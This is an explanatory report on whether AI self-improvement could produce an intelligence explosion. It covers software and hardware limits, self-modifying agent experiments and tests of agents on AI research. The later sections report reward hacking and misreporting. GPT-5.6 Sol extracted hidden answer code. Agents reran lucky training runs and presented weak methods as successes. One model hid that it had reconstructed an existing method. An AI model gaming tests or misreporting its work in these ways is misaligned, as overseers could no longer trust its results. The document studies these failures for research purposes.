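By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, or 10¹⁵ a second for thirty years. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research will need 10²⁸ operations of training, and that once trained it will do as much useful work per operation as a human expert. That AI would have learned 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, or four orders of magnitude. Because both operation counts are uncertain, Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

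The brain figure is uncertain because neurons don't do arithmetic, so it depends on how many operations a computer would need to imitate them. The training figure is a guess about a future system. Six months earlier, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had assumed 10²⁹ operations, which widens the gap by another order of magnitude. Both guesses may be too high, since Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a system trained with 10²⁶ operations could automate AI research, it would be only a hundred times less efficient than the brain, which is the bottom of Forethought's range.

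MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the gap between language models and people at very roughly 100,000 times. They use the same estimate for the brain, so their figure isn't independent support.

People also start life with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model usually starts from random weights. Part of the gap may therefore come from this head start rather than from better learning. But the head start can't include much detailed knowledge, since the human genome holds at most about a billion bits.

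### Beyond the brain

For the second part, Forethought lists ways in which a learner could do better than a person and guesses how much each would help.

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
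| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times |
| The best features of different human brains combined | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Faster and richer communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Forethought thinks 14 is extremely high and suspects that it counts some gains twice, so it lowers the top to 10. That is a 10,000-fold reduction based only on judgement. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and the brain gives a final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

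The first row contributes the most and has the weakest support. Research on language models suggests that training works best with about 20 tokens of text for each weight. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, which correspond to weights, but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second. By the language-model rule, that is about two million times too little data. A smaller network trained on far more data should then perform as well with less computation, and a calculation for Forethought put the reduction at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

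That would mean matching the brain with about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training GPT-2 took about sixty times as many, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe its output as grammatical but essentially meaningless. GPT-2 learned differently from the brain, but the comparison is still a good reason to doubt that the rule applies to brains, and Forethought accepts that it may not. The choice of one piece of data per second is also arbitrary, given how much a person can see and hear in that time.

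Some of the other rows measure different things. Better communication, for example, would make a team of AIs more productive but wouldn't necessarily make any of them learn more efficiently. Forethought also treats the total as room to make models more capable with a fixed amount of training, rather than to match today's models with less training. It's unclear how well reductions in the training needed to match today's models would translate into more capable models.

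Even the low end of the range, a millionfold gain, would be unprecedented. Forethought found no case of training efficiency rising by much more than a hundredfold, the gain that Epoch AI reported for GPT-2 over three years. The 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 is larger, but a millionfold gain is about 1,400 times that. These smaller gains don't show that the limit is close, because researchers were still finding improvements throughout the period.

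The team's central estimate also fell a hundredfold in six months, from the 13 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues gave in February 2025 to 11, the middle of Forethought's August range. One of the two orders of magnitude lost comes from assuming a smaller training run, and the other from a lower guess about how far AI could surpass the brain. Neither change was based on a new measurement of the limit.

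### Forethought's simulation

The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

Forethought estimates that software progress then immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speedup of about 10 when asked for a total, and about 28 when asked about each source of gain separately. Two other methods gave 15 and 21. Forethought chose a median below all of these, partly because it expects weaker AI systems to have already found the easiest improvements by then.

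After this first jump, progress depends on r. Forethought draws a starting value for r from its range of 0.4 to 3.6, then lowers it steadily until it reaches zero at the limit. Forethought runs the calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs.

| Progress at the recent pace | Happens within one year | Happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
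| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress means AI's recent yearly gain from software and computing power combined, which is roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute. Forethought attributes half of that to software, so three years' worth of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. Thirty years' worth in one year would require either enough room for software to raise effective compute by about 30 orders of magnitude, or a new kind of AI that improves without much more effective compute.

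Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously. The 57% is the share of Forethought's own guesses that lead to a year of fast progress. It also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute (σ) is exactly 1, and a lower value would mean slower progress.

With every input at its central value, the equations give about 4.4 years' worth of progress in the first year. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time to each end of its range.

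| Input changed | At the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (0.4 or 3.6) | 1.0 years' worth | 11 years' worth |
| First speedup (2 or 32 times) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limit (6 or 16 orders) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Benefit of adding parallel researchers (0.15 or 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The returns to research (r) matter most, followed by the initial speedup. The distance to the limit matters little here because progress starts to slow long before software reaches it. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over 11 orders of magnitude of software improvement, it drops below 1 after less than two orders of magnitude.

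The distance to the limit matters much more when r is high, so the least certain input has the most influence on the most extreme outcomes. If r starts at 3.6, software reaches the limit or gets very near it within the first year, making 6, 11 or almost 16 years' worth of progress depending on where the limit is. Ten years' worth in one year is impossible if the limit is less than ten orders of magnitude away, as it is in 40% of Forethought's range.

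Forethought's assumption that r falls steadily is also a guess. Forethought says returns could get worse much earlier, perhaps because further progress needs huge experiments, or could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. One variant of the simulation, in which AI takes over research gradually, starts with a higher r and puts the limit three orders of magnitude further away. In that variant, the probability of ten years' worth of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%.

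### Algorithms with a known limit

Engineers can calculate the limit for some parts of the software. For example, a low-level routine that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

Mathematicians now have an exact result for matrix multiplication too. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The ordinary method for two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the true minimum to be 2.

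In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for matrix multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) confirmed this by constructing an explicit method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a second AI-generated proof, released in November, that no method can have a lower exponent.

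A lower exponent might not make training faster. The exponent describes only how quickly the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, and leaves out a constant factor that multiplies the total. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. But if the constant factor were a million for the new method and one for the ordinary method, the new method would need a thousand times as many operations at this size. It would need fewer operations only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, far larger than those in language models.

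Practical obstacles reduce the saving further. AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method, and faster methods tend to move more data and produce larger rounding errors. Weinstein (2026) writes in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that it is still hard to beat conventional methods with fast ones in everyday computing, more than fifty years after Strassen's discovery. Maier also expects the new result to leave practical computing unchanged.

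The lower bound sets the minimum number of operations needed to multiply two matrices, but it doesn't limit learning, because a better training method can reach the same ability with fewer or smaller multiplications. Nobody has proved a similar bound on the computation needed to learn a language or become a good researcher. If the estimate of 10²⁴ operations is right, the brain is evidence that learning at roughly its efficiency is possible, but any claim about greater efficiency is a guess.

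Progress could also stop well before it produces the best possible learner. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that even the best neural network might fall far short of what some other kind of algorithm could do. Training data might lack knowledge that people rarely put into words, or the first AI in the series might be unable to find the next improvement. Ord adds that in fields where the quality of answers can't be checked automatically, some abilities could stay below human level even with unlimited effective compute.

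Early measurements of the self-improvement loop won't reveal where it will stop. Ord shows that even using them to determine whether growth will become explosive requires strong assumptions about what happens later.

### More chips and better chips

Hardware can raise the limit on effective compute even if software stops improving. Davidson and colleagues estimated how far each source of progress could go if physics were the only limit.

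| Source of effective compute | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 orders of magnitude |
| Better chips with current technology | about 2 |
| Better chips with any conventional technology | about 6, including the 2 above |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | a further 9 |

The estimate of six orders of magnitude for better chips comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, and Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per operation. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for chips in early 2025. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

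For the number of chips, they assume that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy use about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000. All the gains combined, including software but excluding solar power from space, come to about 24 orders of magnitude. These are physical limits, not forecasts, and reaching the solar figure would mean capturing a sizeable fraction of the sunlight that reaches the planet. For the near term, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold from their early 2025 size before running into limits on power and other inputs.

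More chips would also help the software loop, so how far software can improve in practice may depend on how many chips there are.

The hardware loops are slower. GovAI notes that a company can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. Ord puts one turn of a loop at seconds for redesigning a scaffold, months for a better pretraining method, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. A better chip design for an existing factory could arrive sooner than a new printing machine, but the factory would still have to make the chips.

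In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described what would happen if this delay shrank with every turn. If AIs do all the work of doubling computer speed, each doubling makes them twice as fast and halves the time to the next, which leads to an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Ord objects that a new generation of chips takes some minimum time to produce, however fast its designers think. That minimum limits how many turns fit into any period, so growth can't become infinite on any date.

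The minimum time each turn of the loop takes matters long before anyone reaches a physical limit. If every turn brings a 50% gain, the loop needs six turns to improve more than tenfold. Six turns take 18 months if each lasts three months, like a large training run, and twelve years if each lasts two years, like a new generation of chips.

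## Experiments with programs that modify themselves

A program that edits its own code can complete a round of self-modification in hours, so researchers can run dozens of rounds and see whether the gains continue. Nobody can yet do this when each round requires training a new model.

### The Gödel machine

The most rigorous design for such a program exists only on paper. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with one routine that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own code, its environment and a utility function, which scores expected future success and counts the cost of computation. It works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it can prove that:

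utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search

The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers every rewrite the machine might find later, so each rewrite it makes is globally optimal in the sense that it never accepts a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be better.

The theorem guarantees that each rewrite helps, but not how much it helps or how many rewrites there will be. A machine that makes one 1% improvement and no others satisfies the theorem, as does a machine that never rewrites itself. Schmidhuber points out that the machine must ignore helpful changes it can't prove helpful, and that some tasks make such proofs impossible. Usually nobody knows in advance whether a provable improvement exists.

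Proofs of this kind are not feasible for language models. A new testing tool might help one model and hinder another, and the only practical way to find out is to try it. The working systems therefore use test scores, which can be wrong, instead of proofs.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks GPT-4 for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself:

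new improver = current improver applied to its own code

To score a new improver, STOP runs it on sample tasks and averages the scores of the solutions it produces. GPT-4, the tasks and the scoring method stay fixed.

The main task was to predict whether a hidden set of bits contained an odd number of ones, using examples that were sometimes mislabelled. Across five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over the first few rounds. It fell with the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. A bad rewrite harms later rounds in this design because it becomes the improver for the next one.

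Zelikman and colleagues then applied an improver that had gone through four rounds to five unfamiliar tasks. It beat the original improver on all of them, by widely varying amounts. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. This is evidence of a better improver because both versions used the same model and started from the same solutions. GPT-4 had replaced the simple "ask and pick the best" method with standard search techniques, such as keeping several promising solutions and developing each further. Zelikman and colleagues say the system is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model itself doesn't change.

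### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to complete coding agents. Their first agent combined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two basic tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
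3. The parent edits its own code to make the change, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to this weight, where α is its score and n is the number of working children it already has:

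weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent that scores 20% and has none. The program therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, since their descendants may score higher. The agents can't change this rule, the archive, the tests or the underlying models.

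After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. The Polyglot figure comes from the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark the best agent scored 30.7%, so the gain was about a third smaller. One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

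The improvements were sensible engineering. Agents learned to replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and to try a task several times and choose the best attempt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with some parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
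| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

When the original agent made every edit, the system still achieved about three-fifths of the self-editing version's gain, but its progress slowed early while the self-editing version kept improving. Both ran for the same number of rounds, but the version with a fixed editor cost less, at about $10,000.

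Some of the gains transferred to other models. On SWE-bench, the best agent's scaffold raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%. The scaffold from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini for its tests, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but a gain of about one point suggests that the Polyglot scaffold mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

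Most successors change how the search decides what to build on. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's potential from its descendants' results, and the Mendel Gödel Machine, which shares information between lineages. Human researchers designed these changes, and they have made most of the improvements to the search procedure from one paper to the next.

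### Loops that change weights or training code

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a model choose how to update its own weights, which a scaffold loop leaves unchanged. The model reads new information and writes a "self-edit", which can include training examples and settings for the training run. A program trains the model on the self-edit and tests the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edit that raised its score.

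SEAL trains the ability to improve directly, so it is closer to true recursion than a loop that rewards only better answers. But its freedom is limited, because people supply a fixed template for the self-edits and a fixed method for updating the weights (*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, 2026). Later systems have more options. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes MetaRSI, which proposes recipes for training a small set of added weights, and SIA, in which an outside agent chooses between editing the scaffold and updating the weights.

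AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves other programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic scorer. Language models propose changes to programs in a database, and the scorer runs the new versions. The best ones go back into the database, along with some kept for variety.

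DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up matrix multiplication code for training the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among its uses. The resulting feedback loop is weak because faster training code shortens the next model's training but doesn't by itself make that model better at proposing code. Amdahl's law also limits the gain, since this code accounts for only part of the training time. AlphaEvolve's own search procedure stays fixed, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out.

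The search procedure may also matter less than its complexity suggests. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared popular code evolution systems with two simple alternatives on mathematical bounds, scaffold design and machine learning competitions, among other tasks. The simple methods did as well or better in every area. They conclude that further gains depend more on the setup around the search than on the search itself, and people still do most of that setup.

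### Did the improver get better?

A system's score can rise without the system becoming better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain that the improver and the program it works on change together. A large late gain could therefore come from a better improver or from a program that had become easier to improve. To tell which, researchers have to give the old and new improvers identical starting programs and equal budgets.

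Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared the new improver with the original. The new improver was clearly better in three of them, including MetaRSI, where it added 7.2 points to a system and the original added 4.9. Chen and colleagues class the results of the fourth, the Self-Taught Optimizer, as mixed.

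The Darwin Gödel Machine's advantage over a fixed editor seems to come at least partly from breaking itself less often, which kept progress going without making each step larger. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalysed its runs and found no sign that better agents made better edits. On SWE-bench, 49% of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33% of edits by the original agent. The original agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the code it was editing changed.

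In *SelfSearch* (2026), a fixed improver did almost as well as one that could itself be improved. When the original agent did all the editing, the final SWE-bench score was 1.7 points lower with a GPT model and 2.9 points lower with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier attempts lowered the score by about as much.

*Skill∞* (2026) reports that a system that writes instructions for agents got better results after revising its own procedure for writing them. Agents passed 55.9% of tests with instructions from the original procedure and 60.7% with instructions from the revised one. The paper attributes the difference to a stricter rule about evidence. The original procedure sometimes accepted a fix just because the new instructions mentioned the problem, while the revised one accepts a fix only if a trial run makes progress on the problem.

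Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in *Hyperagents*. They extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the instructions for how to improve. After running it on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, they moved the resulting improvers to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, these improvers raised the median accuracy from 0% to 63%, while the original improver made no progress. Moving only the improver, without the agent it had built, worked almost as well. The improvers had added a memory and a way to track which changes helped.

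The zero is misleading, though. The starting agent scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format, so the original improver had failed at a fairly basic repair. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the original improver modify itself too, it reached 61% after 200 rounds. The transferred improvers reached 64% in the same number of rounds, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Earlier experience sped up early progress but had little effect on the final score.

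| System | What the test compared | Advantage of the changed improver |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-editing or a fixed editor | 10 to 11 points |
| SelfSearch | Self-editing or a fixed editor | 1.7 to 2.9 points |
| Skill∞ | Revised or original procedure | 4.8 points |
| MetaRSI | Updated or original improver, same start | 2.3 points |
| Hyperagents, 50 rounds | Transferred or original improver, both fixed | 63 points |
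| Hyperagents, 200 rounds | Transferred or original improver, both self-editing | 3 points, not significant |

Changing the improver usually helps at least a little, which is some evidence for recursion but doesn't show how the gains change over successive generations. The sizes of the gains aren't comparable because the benchmarks differ. MetaRSI's updated improver achieved about 1.5 times the gain of the original, but only repeating the comparison over many generations would show whether that advantage lasts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their own results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

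Researchers also can't use these experiments to estimate r, the returns to research, because the experiments measure benchmark points per round, and nobody knows how to convert those into doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

### Why the gains flatten

Early gains are large partly because researchers often begin with a deliberately simple agent, which basic repairs can improve a lot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also started their system from ProofAutoGrader, a mathematics grader that people had already refined. After 200 rounds, its accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%, a far smaller gain than the system made when it started from a simple agent.

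**The frozen model** also limits improvement. A scaffold can give a model better tools and more attempts, but the model still has to produce a correct solution and usually has to recognise it. In the Self-Taught Optimizer experiments, for example, the same loop improved performance with GPT-4 but reduced it with GPT-3.5.

However, progress can stop for reasons other than the model. *Parthenon Law* (2026) ran a scaffold loop on ten difficult legal tasks with two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Accuracy with the OpenAI model rose from 45.3% to 55.8% in a few jumps separated by flat stretches, and the two models finished within 0.4 points of each other. The close finish suggests that the tasks or the search limited both models.

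**Noise in the tests** can produce the whole curve by itself. Chen and colleagues work out what happens when a program tests a starting agent and 99 changes that make no difference. If the errors in the scores are random and independent, the second agent tested has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. A program that accepts every new record will then accept this many useless changes on average:

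1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final record will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the first score. If the standard deviation is 5 points, that is an apparent gain of about 12.5 points. Records become rarer as testing goes on, so the curve rises quickly and then flattens, much like the curve of a system that really improves. In real experiments, agents usually face the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent and the calculation can't be used to correct any particular result.

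*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) found that when a program accepted every update with a higher score, about 46% of those updates were actually worse. A statistical test reduced that to about 3%. Programs can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one early version of the Self-Taught Optimizer, a solution returned its answers in an unexpected format and was scored as over 1,000% accurate.

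Overfitting gets worse when the system helps judge itself. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their true accuracy stayed the same. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to prevent this by letting the evaluators change but checking each new one against fixed correct answers.

A limited search can get stuck even when better solutions exist. In *Organon* (2026), an agent revises its own search method while working on scientific and mathematical problems. On one geometry problem, its best result did not improve for 35 attempts, until it changed how it allocated computing time. On another problem, a plateau of 41 attempts ended after it began showing its workers the best competing solution. These cases show that a search can improve again after a long plateau, but without a second run that kept the old method, we can't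 be sure that the revisions caused the improvements.

### From small loops to loops that train new models

When a loop that changes only the scaffold stops improving, it has reached a limit for one search, with one model, on one set of tests. A research loop can also replace the model, so that limit doesn't apply to it. In a small example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent scored 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same scaffold scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model had scored no better than the old one with the simple starting scaffold. The better model and the better scaffold each made the other more useful, and a scaffold-only loop can't get that gain.

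The small experiments also keep most of the training data, algorithms and tests fixed, so they can't show whether changing those would restart progress after a plateau.

For the same reason, rapid early gains in a small loop don't imply rapid gains in a research loop. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang, Hu and colleagues about $350. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out that testing one proposed change to a language model's training requires a full training run. Its system, LM2LM, learns mainly from predictions of how much each proposal would help, and uses a small number of real runs to correct the predictor. This reduces the compute needed for feedback, but it works only as long as the predictions remain accurate for methods unlike those already tested.

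## Tests of AI agents on AI research

Few research groups can afford to train a new model in every round of a self-improvement loop, but they can test one step of the loop. They give an agent an AI research task, such as speeding up a training program or inventing a training method, and compare its results with human researchers' results. Agents now do far better than people on some of these tasks and still do badly on others.

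### Tasks with a fixed score

Anthropic runs the same test every time it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Opus 4 therefore doubled the speed about 1.6 times and Mythos Preview about 5.7 times, compared with an estimated 2 times for the researcher.

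Public benchmarks show a similar rise. In RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, agents and human experts work on the same seven machine-learning engineering problems. The best agents then scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Agents have since beaten expert results on several tasks of this type. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including training GPT-2-level models more efficiently and improving the tools of an automated research program.

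Some of these benchmarks are now too easy to measure how much better the next models are. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

Agents can also do well when people choose how to score the results but leave the method open. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation.

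This result is probably the best evidence that agents can do more than engineering, but the comparison with the two researchers isn't equal. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Agents can also cheat on tests that have a fixed score. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated its cheating attempts.

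### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new training method on their own. Its evaluation, InnovationEval, compares an agent's method with one from a recent paper that the model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that fails a programming problem gets only a signal that the attempt failed, which is little help in finding the faulty line. But running the code often produces an error message too. SDPO adds that message to the model's input, recomputes the model's predictions for its attempt, and trains the model to make those predictions without the message. Because the training targets come from the model itself, the method doesn't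 need a stronger model as a teacher.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline and asked each to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one GPU for 125 days, and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. For example, if the baseline had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol would have scored 51.5. A generous assessment gave Sol 35%, but the figure fell to 15% when Epoch counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method and compared scores after similar training times, since the method made training significantly slower. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve on the baseline.

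Both agents wrote up their work as a success. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the ones that scored well. Choosing the luckiest runs makes a useless method look better than the baseline. The transcripts show that both models recognised this problem. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only briefly and only for some of the results. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or that they drew on existing work.

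If a company can't trust its agents' reports, people have to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agents save. In a fully automated loop, later research would build on the false gains in those reports.

Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test became one of implementing a known method rather than inventing it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, without disclosing this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a lack of ideas was not the agents' only difficulty.

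The 15% result concerns one method, SDPO, which became the target because it had succeeded, so it is not the share of a researcher's work that AI can do. Many human projects improve nothing, and most of those never become papers. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's models can do, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited this model's abilities in frontier AI research. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

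### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues also removed the fixed score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked original authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

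The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for GPUs and full web access. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, needing help with only one software bug. Of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't fix.

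Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent failed to build a detector and then argued that no detector of that kind could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

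The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, went wrong in almost the opposite way. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the most promising one properly. It also made no new contribution.

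The study is small and has an obvious risk of bias. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But some of the faults don't depend on anyone's taste. For instance, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

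METR has since found a similar weakness with a different task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November tests, which include longer and more open-ended work than its earlier ones. In one test, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

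### Scores, feedback and judgement

In the speed test, an agent can try a change, time the program and know almost at once whether the change helped. It can try so many ideas that it doesn't need good judgement about which to try. Developers can also use the same kind of score to train models, which is probably partly why agents have improved so much at these tasks.

Epoch's task also had a numerical score, but a training run takes much more compute than timing a program, and chance affects the result. If one run took 30 GPU-hours, the whole budget would allow only 100 runs. An agent with so few runs has to choose its experiments well and recognise when an apparent gain is noise. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent also had to decide what would count as an answer.

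AI reviewers might eventually supply the missing score. If they could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on their scores, and open-ended research would become more like the speed test. The reviewers' rejections in this study are encouraging, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

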